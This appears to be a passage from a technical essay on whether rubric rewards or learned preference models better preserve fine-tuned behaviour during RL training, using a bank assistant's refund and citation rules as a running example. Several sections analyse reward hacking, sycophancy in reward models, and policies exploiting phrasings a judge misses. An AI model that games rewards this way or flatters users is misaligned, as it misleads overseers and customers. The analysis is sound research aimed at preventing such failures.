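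The bank could instead hire annotators who know that the assistant must never promise a refund. Suppose they prefer A to C 95% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the score gap equals the logarithm of the odds, so A should now lead C by log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. If the other scores stay the same, C falls from 2.1 to −1.74, and the advantages of A, B, C and D become +0.78, +1.08, −1.43 and −0.42. Training now discourages C, which promises a refund, the most. It still favours B because nobody told these annotators about the word limit.

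If only some annotators know the rule, the result depends on their share. When those who know it choose C 5% of the time and the others choose it 71% of the time, A and C tie if about 32% of annotators know the rule. Below that share, the preference model still rewards the promise.

The labelled comparisons also have to include pairs that differ in the behaviour being taught. Shapira and colleagues show that a score gap between agreeing and correcting answers can come only from comparisons that contain one of each. By the same logic, only pairs in which one reply promises a refund and the other doesn't can teach the refund rule. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparison answers from SFT models, but the bank's SFT checkpoint has already learned to avoid such promises. If 2% of its replies promise a refund, only about 39 of 1,000 random pairs would contain one reply that does and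 one that doesn't. The better SFT worked, the less a preference model trained on its output learns about the behaviour it should protect. The bank could address this by deliberately writing replies that promise refunds and including them in the comparisons.

A model that labels answers doesn't always apply the rules it has been given. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's open model Gemma chose between answers guided by Claude's constitution, a statement of principles that explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

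### The case for preference models

People can often recognise good work without being able to specify it. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about an hour of human choices between short video clips, and noted that it was unclear how to write a reward for a backflip by hand. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the learned reward scored the rest.

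Tone in the bank's replies, like the backflip, is easier to judge than to define. Most annotators would prefer a kinder reply to a curt one, even if both pass the criteria on greetings and insults. Their comparisons also capture judgement about when to apologise, how much detail a worried customer needs and which of two correct explanations is easier to follow. The bank's staff may never have put these preferences into words, in which case no rubric they write would include them.

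A preference model also works on prompts for which nobody has written criteria. Ouyang and colleagues needed no human labels for the prompts in their reinforcement learning run. Scoring also takes little compute. A conventional preference model processes an answer once and outputs a number, so the run of 153,600 answers described earlier would take 153,600 passes. That is about half the number of judge calls needed for two rubric criteria, and the preference model would not have to write out any verdicts.

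These advantages depend on the comparisons reflecting what the developer wants. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, warned that labellers' approval of a model's answers shows only that training fitted the labellers' judgements. Those judgements may still not reflect what the developers care about.

### Known biases

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness affect the choices of four reward models and three general language models acting as judges. The researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models chose the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1%. Across all five features, their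 choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

People mostly shared the reward models' preference for lists. The models disagreed with people most often about vagueness and jargon, where they did so more than half the time. In a sample of the models' training data, annotators had chosen the answer with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one answer contained it. Training may have amplified this slight preference into a much stronger one in the models.

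Newer models have different faults. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of a public ranking. They paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct ones, in short and padded versions. The oldest model favoured padding, but several newer ones penalised it so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Those models' developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected.

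A preference model that gives higher scores to long answers would gradually train the assistant to exceed the bank's 150-word limit. One that favours short answers would happen to keep them within the limit, but might also reward the assistant for dropping the link to the policy page.

The same study found sycophancy in all five models. Fein and colleagues used only questions on which a model gave its highest score to the correct answer, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models switched to the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases. They also penalised uncertainty. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer lowered their accuracy by 22.6% on average. An assistant that had learned to admit when it couldn't confirm a fee might unlearn that under such a reward.

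Style had a weaker effect. The correlation between an answer's score and how typical the answer was of a particular language model's writing averaged only about 0.1, though it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some individual models.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. They scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, and the agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts. This bias is common enough to matter in a training run. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in 2025 after flattery became a problem.

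Developers can try to subtract a known bias from the reward, but the model being trained may then exploit another one. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO and added a penalty for length. This shortened the answers but also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared without the penalty, and the result held across four random seeds. If the bank patched its preference model to enforce the word limit, it would have to recheck the other rules.

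Another remedy is to add pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses, as the bank could do with deliberately bad replies. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that this reduced conflicts with human judgement from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the conflicts remained.

A rubric doesn't automatically avoid these biases either, because a language model usually grades the answers against it. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, language model judges chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. However, those judges were picking the better of two answers. A judge that only has to check a specific rubric item, such as whether a reply promises a refund, has less opportunity to reward flattery.

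### Preference models that reason or consult a rubric

Some preference models read both answers and write out their reasoning before they name a winner. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) cites J1 and Think-RM as leading examples. Reinforcement learning rewards such a model when its choice matches the annotator's. Unlike a language model that is only prompted to act as a judge, it has learned from comparisons. Developers can read the reasoning, but training still rewards agreement with the labels. If annotators liked refund promises, training would reward reasoning that excuses the promise more than reasoning that objects to it.

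Other models include a rubric but still learn from preferences. The reward in *From Constitutions to Control* combines rubric features, with weights fitted to preference labels. Inspecting these weights, which an ordinary preference model does not have, showed a positive weight on sycophancy. The paper suggests restricting the signs of the weights to prevent such errors.

C2 goes further and learns to write the rubric as well. Its training needs only pairs with a preferred answer:

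1. A language model writes 16 candidate rubrics for each pair, each containing a list of yes-or-no questions.
2. The same model judges the pair with and without each rubric. A rubric counts as helpful if it leads to the annotator's choice and makes the model more confident in it, and as misleading if it does the reverse.
3. One copy of the model learns to write helpful rubrics. Another, the verifier, learns to pick the better answer and to recognise misleading rubrics.
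4. In use, the verifier follows a rubric that it considers helpful and otherwise judges the pair without one.

The last step matters because a bad rubric can be worse than none. On 300 difficult pairs, a verifier built on the open model Qwen3-8B chose correctly 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a poor one. When nine out of ten rubrics were poor, C2 was still right about 70% of the time, compared with 52% for a reasoning model that couldn't reject them. C2 uses about 2.5 times as many tokens as that model.

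This safeguard could, however, undermine the bank's refund rule. C2 defines a helpful rubric as one that leads to the annotators' choice. If the annotators preferred reply C, the question "Does the reply avoid promising a refund?" would steer the verifier towards reply A, and C2 would learn to treat the question as misleading. C2 is therefore better understood as a preference model that uses a rubric as non-binding guidance.

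Kawabata and Sugawara also used C2 to train a policy, starting from the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3. For each of 20,000 prompts, they generated eight answers, ran a tournament between them and trained on the resulting pairs with direct preference optimisation. The policy's win rate on a length-adjusted chat benchmark rose from 12.8% to 25.0%, compared with 19.0% when the reasoning model without rubrics chose the pairs. Both policies learned from preference models, and the tests measured which answers a judge liked but did not check whether the habits from SFT had survived.

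## What theory says about behaviour the reward does not measure

Every reward leaves some behaviour unmeasured. The bank's five rules don't cover tone, and annotators who don't know the refund rule can't teach it to a preference model. Some theoretical work predicts that reinforcement learning will steadily degrade whatever the reward omits, while other results imply that most omitted behaviour stays as it was after SFT. These results rest on different assumptions, not all of which hold for a model that writes short answers to customers.

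### Competition for a shared resource

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give the best-known argument for decay. They model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward covers only some of them. Their argument has four premises:

1. The person always benefits from more of any attribute.
2. All the attributes draw on a shared, limited resource. Once it runs out, the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.
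3. The reward increases with every attribute it covers and ignores the rest.
4. The robot keeps optimising until the reward is as high as it can go.

If the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward will be at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resource to increase a rewarded attribute. That would raise the reward, so the state would not be final.

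This may not hurt the person, since gains in the rewarded attributes could make up for the losses. A second theorem identifies when those gains can't. Loosely, the person's welfare falls below any given level if raising any attribute far enough is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. Diminishing returns typically create these conditions.

One of their examples is a recommendation system whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. A balanced system has 5 of each, for a total value of 20. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement, and no amount can go below zero, the optimum is about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total value of 14.1. In their simulation, the true value first rose and then fell, whichever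 pair of attributes they rewarded.

For text answers, the second premise is the doubtful one. In a reply of under 150 words, a longer explanation of the fee leaves less room for the link to the policy page, so a reward for good explanations could lead the assistant to drop the link. But the assistant needs no extra words to avoid promising a refund, and writing in the customer's language doesn't interfere with citing the policy. The theorem therefore gives the bank a reason to worry about citations but very little reason to worry about the other two rules.

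The other premises also match practice only loosely. Developers stop training long before the reward reaches its maximum, and many add a KL penalty. A yes-or-no criterion also gives no further reward once the answer meets it, so if the explanation already has full marks, replacing the link with more explanation does not raise the score. A preference model's score has no such ceiling and can keep rising as the explanation gets longer or warmer. That is closer to the third premise, which is a modest point in favour of rubrics.

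Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply a similar argument directly to language models. Their model spreads a fixed amount of effort over many qualities, of which the evaluation covers only some. If w is the true importance of a quality and r is its weight in the evaluation, the model acts as if the quality had the weight

λr + (1 − λ)w

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives behaviour, as opposed to goals the model has already absorbed. An omitted quality has no r, so it keeps only (1 − λ)w. If λ is 0.8, a rule that the rubric covers at its true importance keeps its full weight, while an omitted rule keeps a fifth of it. Effort therefore moves towards the covered rules. Good SFT should make λ smaller and so reduce the damage.

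Wang and Huang claim that this holds for any method of evaluation. They add that a reward model with a single overall score controls only one dimension of quality, however sophisticated it is internally. But a rubric reward also reaches GRPO as one number, so this objection would apply to both. The two should be compared by which qualities change that number. Wang and Huang also concede that an omitted quality can benefit from effort put into a related one. For example, if the assistant has to open the policy page to get the fee right, rewarding correct fees may also preserve the citations.

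The argument from shared resources therefore bears more on which behaviours a reward covers than on whether it comes from a rubric or a preference model. A rubric covers the rules in the bank, while a preference model covers whatever annotators noticed, such as kindness. Which one omits more of what the model learned in SFT depends on the rubric and the comparisons used.

Rubrics are easier to repair than preference models. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies for attributes the reward omits. One is to hold them all constant, which removes the problem in theory but is hard to do when the attributes are numerous and partly unknown. The other is to revise the reward regularly so that it covers the attributes that matter most at the time. They prove that this improves outcomes as long as the robot doesn't move far between revisions and doesn't waste resources. The bank could apply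 the second remedy by pausing training, running its held-out checks and adding a criterion for any rule the model now follows less often. Revising a rubric takes a new sentence or a changed weight, whereas a preference model needs new comparisons and another round of training.

### When a reward can be gamed

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask, without assuming a shared resource, whether increasing an imperfect reward can ever be safe. They call a reward hackable if it and the true goal rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

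Suppose a bank wants replies that explain fees clearly and cite the policy page. Policy P explains fees clearly in 90% of replies and cites the page in 96%, while the figures for policy Q are 91% and 81%. A reward for clarity alone is hackable because it ranks Q above P, although the bank prefers P.

Their main theorem is that if the policies under consideration include all those that choose actions according to probabilities, an unhackable reward must either rank every policy exactly as the true goal does or give them all the same score. Limiting the comparison to policies that already score well doesn't remove this restriction.

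Their example of a cleaning robot shows why probabilities matter. The owner values three clean rooms equally, but the reward covers only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot cleans each room either always or never, this reward is safe, because any plan that earns more also cleans at least as many rooms. The reward is no longer safe if the robot can clean a room with some probability in between. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point and produces one clean room. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the bedroom 90% of the time earns only 0.9 points, even though it produces 1.9 clean rooms on average.

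Skalse and colleagues show that a useful unhackable reward always exists for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that theorem to require that the policies' patterns of action not all lie on a single line.

The severe theorem may not strictly apply to a language model, even though the model samples its words. The theorem requires a set of policies with some volume, but a network has far fewer adjustable weights than there are possible replies, so it can produce only a thin slice of all conceivable policies. Skalse and colleagues leave thin infinite sets partly unresolved. This gap gives little reassurance in practice, because P and Q are both plausible results of training.

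Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. The same reasoning applies to rubrics, because no rubric captures everything the developer wants, so their theorem favours neither kind of reward. The theorem also shows only that hacking is possible. They stress that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and cite an earlier experiment with hand-made rewards in which hacking appeared in five of nine settings.

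A less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts, is closer to the bank's concern. By this definition, a reward that correlates with the true goal under a reference policy is hackable only if fully optimising it leads to a policy that does worse on that goal than the reference. If the SFT checkpoint is the reference, this means training did more harm than good overall. But compliance with a single rule could still collapse while the total improved.

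### What the KL penalty preserves

Neither argument so far includes the KL penalty. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a KL distance to a reference policy was still the most popular way to restrain reinforcement learning on learned rewards in 2026. With this penalty, the policy that maximises the training objective has an exact form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

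The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls the result the "reward-tilted reference".

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. For one prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible answers. At the maximum, a small change in any answer's probability must leave the objective unchanged, apart from a constant c that keeps the total at 1. This requires

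r(y) − β(log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + c = 0

for every answer y. Solving for π(y) gives the formula above. Physicists know the same shape as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points out.

Z is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it drops out when we compare two of them:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) · exp((r₁ − r₂) / β)

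Suppose 2% of the SFT checkpoint's replies promise a refund, a promise raises the reward by 0.5 because it makes the reply seem more helpful, and β is 0.1. The odds of a promise start at 2 to 98. At the optimum, training has multiplied them by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148, which makes them roughly 3 to 1, so about 75% of replies promise a refund.

A criterion against refund promises reduces the gain. The table shows the result for different penalties.

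| Cost of a promise under the criterion | Net gain from promising | Replies with a promise at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no criterion) | +0.5 | 75% |
| 0.3 | +0.2 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.7% |
| 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.01% |

A criterion protects the rule only if breaking the rule loses at least as much reward as it gains. With a penalty of 0.3, violations are much rarer than with no criterion but still more than six times as common as before training. The bank's rubric gives the refund rule 4 of its 10 points, so a promise that breaks the rule loses 0.4. If such promises gained 0.5 elsewhere, the violation rate would settle at about 5%, even though the rule has the largest weight.

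The formula doesn't depend on where the reward comes from, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out for rewards from human preferences and from automatic checks of correctness. In the earlier example with a preference model, the reply with a refund promise scored 0.9 points above the one that followed every rule. At the same β, that gap would raise the share of promises from 2% to 99%. When annotators knew the rule, the reply with the promise scored 2.94 points lower, so promises would practically disappear. A preference model can therefore protect a rule as firmly as a rubric can. The rubric's advantage is that the bank sets the penalty itself, instead of depending on what annotators knew and noticed.

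That advantage shrinks if the judge misses violations. Suppose a promise gains 0.5 in reward and incurs a penalty of 0.6, but the judge overlooks a fifth of the promises. If it misses them at random, every promise has an expected penalty of 0.48, and violations settle at about 2.4%. If it always misses the same fifth, such as those with a particular vague phrasing, those promises keep their full gain of 0.5. Violations then rise to about 38%, nearly all of them in the phrasing the judge misses. The judge's average error rate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The same problem arises when promises differ in how much they gain, because the optimal policy shifts towards those that gain most.

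By contrast, the formula predicts no change in behaviour that has no connection to the reward. If replies with and without a citation have the same distribution of rewards on a given question, the penalty keeps their proportions exactly as they were. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The ideal target distribution gives zero probability to every text with a curse word and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts.

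Behaviour that the reward does not measure still changes when it is correlated with the reward. If replies without the link score 0.1 higher on average because they have more room to explain the fee, their share would rise from 4% to about 10%, assuming the difference is the same for every reply. The link and the explanation compete for space, as in the previous argument, but here the penalty limits the damage, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot would have dropped the link altogether.

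Korbak and colleagues also show that without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, or on several if they tie, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Among tied answers, the objective does not favour the mix that SFT taught. Some rubric runs in the literature use no KL term, so they lack even the formula's limited guarantee.

The formula describes an ideal end point, and training may stop well short of it. It also treats each answer's probability as separately adjustable, but a network stores many behaviours in the same weights. Training a model to explain things more clearly could therefore affect its citations, even if the reward did not link the two.

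GRPO doesn't have quite the same end point either, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward, and GRPO's version of the penalty acts like a KL divergence measured in the opposite direction. With two possible answers and very large groups, the result depends on which answer has the higher reward, not on how much higher it is.

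Their formula makes the outcomes in the bank's example more extreme. With β at 0.1 and the same 2% starting rate, refund promises reach 99% if they gain any reward, whether 0.5 or 0.01. If they lose any reward, they fall to about four in a million. The break-even point is the same as before, but the rate jumps there instead of changing gradually. Real replies have many different rewards, so the size of the gain matters again, relative to the overall spread. Vojnovic and Yun show that dropping the division and using the ordinary KL penalty gives an objective like the standard one.

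Under the KL argument, rubrics have an advantage for rules that the developer has named and weighted heavily enough, and can check reliably. Only experiments can show how much a violation raises a real reward and whether training gets near the optimum.

### Why GRPO gets no signal from a rule that every answer follows

Even a heavily weighted criterion has no effect on training when every reply in the group meets it. Suppose all four replies to the overdraft question are in the customer's language. The language rule is worth 3 of the 10 points, so it adds 0.3 to every reward. The group's average also rises by 0.3 and the standard deviation stays the same, so all four advantages are the same as they would be without the rule.

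If every answer also ties on all the other criteria, the group's rewards have no effect on the update. Any KL penalty still applies, as a lemma in *ExTra* (2026) makes explicit. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that loss curves and accuracy can look stable when rewards tie in this way.

Such ties are common under pass-or-fail rewards. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) logged 800 groups of four answers to school mathematics problems and found that 69% of the groups provided no training signal. In *PAPO* (2026), the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% as a model improved. A rubric with several criteria produces fewer complete ties, but each criterion still stops distinguishing between answers as the policy masters it.

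When SFT has taught a habit well, most groups of sampled replies provide no information about it. For example, if the policy breaks a rule in 1% of replies, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one lapse is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. In the other 92% of groups, every reply follows the rule, so comparing the replies provides no information about it.

| Replies that break the rule | Groups of 8 with a lapse | Groups of 64 with a lapse |
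|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |

Training still gets a weak signal. In a run with 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, about five groups per step would contain a lapse if the rule applied to every prompt. GRPO can penalise these lapses strongly. Under a pass-or-fail reward, a single failure among eight answers gets the advantage of −2.65 mentioned earlier, whereas the formula in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives two failures only −1.73 each. With a weighted rubric, the penalty may be much weaker, or the lapse may even be rewarded, as with the reply that ran over the word limit and still scored above average.

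A rubric therefore corrects lapses after they appear and does not hold behaviour fixed. Updates that make explanations clearer can shift the network's weights and raise the lapse rate, and the citation rule can't counteract this until lapses turn up among the sampled replies. Training then pushes the rate back down if each lapse loses more reward than it gains, but reinforces the lapse if it loses less. The rubric can't correct lapses from a rule that never comes up in the training prompts. If the bank leaves fraud reports out of its reinforcement learning data, the model could gradually stop following the handover rule without any effect on the reward.

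Larger groups catch more lapses, though they require more answers and grading. The bank could also include more prompts that tempt the assistant to break a rule, such as angry demands for a refund. *Gradient Starvation* proposes replacing the usual advantage with +1 for every pass and −1 for every failure, which gives a signal even when all answers agree. If the reward checks a single rule, this would reinforce compliant replies in groups without a lapse. The paper demonstrates the idea on correct answers, and the result may not carry over to preserving a taught habit.

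Most of this applies equally to preference models. If every reply is in the right language, a preference model that has learned to reward this habit gives them all the same credit for it, so the habit gets no more reinforcement than it would from a rubric.

The two rewards differ when all the replies to a prompt are good. If eight replies all meet every criterion, they get the same rubric reward, and the prompt has no further effect on the policy through the reward. A preference model will almost always score them slightly differently, perhaps because of warmth or length. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that advantages within a group always add up to zero, so some of these good replies must get negative advantages. GRPO also rescales small score differences to the size of large ones, so any habit correlated with them can shift.

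Here a rubric should disturb finished behaviour less than a preference model, as long as its verdicts are exact. Inconsistent verdicts or an overall rating from 1 to 10 would break the ties, and training would start changing the behaviour again. Developers who discard tied groups and sample new answers also lose part of the benefit, because they keep training on whatever differences they find. When answers tie, the assistant stops improving on anything the rubric leaves out, including the kindness that a preference model might have taught it.

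## How accurately judges and preference models score fixed answers

A rubric can protect the bank's refund rule only if the judge detects refund promises, and a preference model can protect it only if it gives answers containing them lower scores. Researchers test judges and preference models by having them score finished answers and comparing the results with human judgements. These tests measure how reliable each reward is before a policy starts to exploit it. They don't involve training a policy, so they can't show whether behaviour from SFT survives reinforcement learning or which reward preserves it better.

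### Two ways to measure accuracy

Researchers usually check a judge one verdict at a time. Suppose the bank's staff read 100 replies about fees and find that 96 cite the policy page. A judge that marks every reply as citing it agrees with the staff 96% of the time, yet never catches a lapse. The medical benchmark HealthBench therefore uses a measure called macro-F1, which *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, also adopts. For each verdict, "met" or "not met", the F1 score is

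F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

For each verdict, TP is the number of times the judge gives it correctly, FP is the number of times the judge gives it wrongly, and FN is the number of times the judge should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The judge that passes everything gets 0.98 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is 0.49. Some studies report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

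The usual measure of a preference model's accuracy is how often it gives its highest score to the answer people preferred, or to the correct one. Random guessing succeeds 50% of the time with two answers and 25% with four.

A score of 80% therefore means different things for a judge and a preference model. A judge can get several criteria wrong and still put two answers in the right order, because its mistakes may cancel out. It can also get every criterion right and still disagree with people's choices. Under the bank's rubric, a judge that makes no mistakes ranks reply A, which follows every rule, above reply C, which promises a refund. In the earlier example, 71% of annotators who didn't know the rule chose C, so this judge would agree with 29% of them.

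### Judges compared with people

HealthBench's public validation data contain physicians' verdicts on individual criteria. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, compared model judges with those physicians on 52 cases. The judges agreed with the physicians at a macro-F1 of 0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728 between physicians.

The judges came fairly close to the physicians' level of agreement, but that level is modest. When pairs of physicians marked 911 criteria for *JHealthBench-L*, they gave the same verdict on 75.6%. *ClinConsensus* reports that the hard cases are often plausible answers that leave something implicit, such as the point at which a symptom becomes an emergency. The bank's staff might likewise disagree about whether "we'll see about getting that back to you" is a promise, in which case no judge could match all of their verdicts.

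Rao and Callison-Burch tested judges on college chemistry answers that teaching staff had marked against 27 yes-or-no criteria. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the staff on 78.0% of 819 decisions, and on 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. With the examples, it corrected 54 verdicts but got 32 wrong that it had previously got right. A much smaller model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned for this task reached 86.8% agreement.

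They also had two judges, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade reports from three research assistants. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53, and ranked the three systems in the same order. But Gemini gave OpenAI's system 0.771 out of 1, while Claude gave it 0.620. The judges disagreed on about 28% of the criteria for critical analysis, compared with about 15% of those for lists or depth.

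Their third dataset, 100 invented chatbot conversations, is weaker evidence because a language model also wrote most of the reference labels. Gemini agreed with the labels on factual accuracy 87% of the time, and its scores were too generous overall. It recognised 70% of the answers labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. A judge that misses so many overlong answers could not reliably enforce the bank's word limit.

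The choice of judge affected accuracy more than any refinement of the procedure. On 80 of these conversations, Gemini matched 60.4% of the labels, the small GPT-5.4-nano matched 51.0%, and the older Llama 3.1 8B matched 19.4%, with a kappa of about zero. Taking a majority vote over several Gemini runs added at most 1.1 percentage points.

Small judging errors add up when an answer has to meet every criterion. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,645 prompts with rubrics written by experts. OpenAI's o3-mini judges each criterion, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets them all. If a judge wrongly failed 5% of met criteria and its errors were independent, it would reject about 30% of perfect answers to a prompt with seven criteria.

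He et al. fine-tuned a judge on human verdicts because they found that an off-the-shelf one was not the best choice for training. The chemistry results also favour a judge trained for the task. The bank could train one for its refund rule if its staff marked enough borderline replies.

### Preference models on RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. In five of the six domains, the model has to score the one right answer above three wrong ones. The table shows the leading preference model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, beside Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model prompted to act as a judge.

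| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Several equally good answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The results on precise instructions matter most for the bank. Each prompt in this domain includes a rule such as "Answer without the letter u", and only one of the four answers obeys it. The next 20 models in the ranking scored between 35.0% and 61.9%. A code-checked criterion would get every case right, because Malik and colleagues used programs to decide which answers obeyed the rule. There is a very strong case for using a program instead of a preference model to check word limits and similar rules.

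The last domain covers questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among the correct ones. Training against a model that passes this test can still disturb fine-tuned behaviour, because GRPO magnifies the small score differences that remain among correct answers.

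### Both rewards on one scale

A rubric judge can take the same tests as a preference model if its verdicts decide which of two answers is better. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, compared the two in this way. Their system works in four steps:

1. A general language model reads two answers and lists how they differ.
2. It writes weighted criteria for those differences, following a written guide.
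3. It compares the answers on each criterion, on a scale from −2 to +2.
4. A weighted average of these scores decides the winner.

The system compares the answers in both orders and declares a tie if the two results conflict. The table compares it with Skywork-Reward-V2 on four benchmarks. Among them, RM-Bench tests whether a scorer can detect small errors regardless of style, JudgeBench uses difficult reasoning problems, and PPE contains human preferences.

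| Scorer | RewardBench 2 | PPE, Chinese part | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 79.6 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 84.1 |
| Rubric system, Qwen3 235B | 90.7 | 82.3 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 89.4 |
| Rubric system, Qwen3 235B, scoring answers singly | 86.1 | 76.2 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 86.1 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 8B | 78.2 | 76.4 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
| Rubric system, Qwen3 8B | 75.1 | 73.5 | 92.4 | 89.5 | 82.6 |

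Jia and colleagues claim that the judge leads the strongest open preference model by 5.1 points, and they give that model's average as 84.3. Its four scores average 84.1, so the lead is slightly larger. But the judge has 235 billion parameters and the preference model has 8 billion, so much of the lead could come from the judge's size.

The two rows with Qwen3 8B make a fairer comparison. The rubric system still leads by 5 points on average because it does much better on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, though the preference model scores higher on the other two. The small judge did particularly badly on the precise instructions in RewardBench 2, scoring 26.9%, whereas Malik and colleagues report 50.0% for the preference model with the same base. A small judge may therefore not enforce the exact rules a developer wants to preserve, even when the rubric states them.

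The rubric system also learned from preferences, but it used about 2,000 labelled pairs, while the preference model trained on 26 million. Jia and colleagues refined the system's written guide until its choices matched people's on those 2,000 pairs. The large judge scored 90.7 on RewardBench 2 with the refined guide, compared with 85.4 with the original.

The bank's rubric most resembles the version that scores answers one at a time. Although that version uses a much larger judge, it leads the best preference model by only 2 points and scores below it on PPE. All four benchmarks measure general quality, and none tests whether a scorer would catch a violation of one company's policy.

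### Whether the criteria are any good

Even a perfect judge can't make up for bad criteria. Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, describe four ways a criterion or rubric can fail:

- An unfair criterion demands something the task doesn't require.
- An incomplete rubric omits a requirement on which answers really differ.
- A non-discriminative criterion gets the same verdict for every answer.
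- A non-checkable criterion can't be settled from the evidence, so the verdict may change from one judge to the next.

These faults are hard to see by reading the rubric alone. In one example, a user wants a column of totals added to a spreadsheet. One attempt writes formulas and another pastes in fixed numbers, which will be wrong as soon as someone edits the data. A rubric that checks only the totals gives both full marks. The proposed method compares several attempts at a task, looks for differences that no criterion covers, and revises the rubric.

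RubricCraft was tested on 259 spreadsheet tasks, each attempted by three models. With ordinary rubrics that a model wrote from the task alone, the judge passed 42.6% of wrong spreadsheets. With RubricCraft's rubrics, it passed 29.5% of them, and it failed none of the spreadsheets that the benchmark accepts. The first drafts of these rubrics did about as well, so revision contributed little to the improvement. RubricCraft was also given the differences between the reference solution and the original file. Some reference solutions were wrong, so these error rates are approximate.

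The judge's accuracy also depended on the evidence it was given. Using the RubricCraft rubrics, it passed 43% to 52% of one model's wrong spreadsheets when the files lacked their computed values, compared with 29.5% to 35.2% when the values were present. The bank's judge likewise needs the action log to grade fraud handovers.

In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) test whether each criterion is necessary. A model writes the best answer it can that violates the criterion, then edits it as little as possible to comply. If the edit doesn't improve the answer, they reject the criterion. For example, a question about prime numbers doesn't need the criterion "Check the options in at least two separate reasoning steps", because a good answer can settle the question in one step. They also run the test in reverse, editing a compliant answer to break the criterion, and keep only criteria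 that pass both tests.

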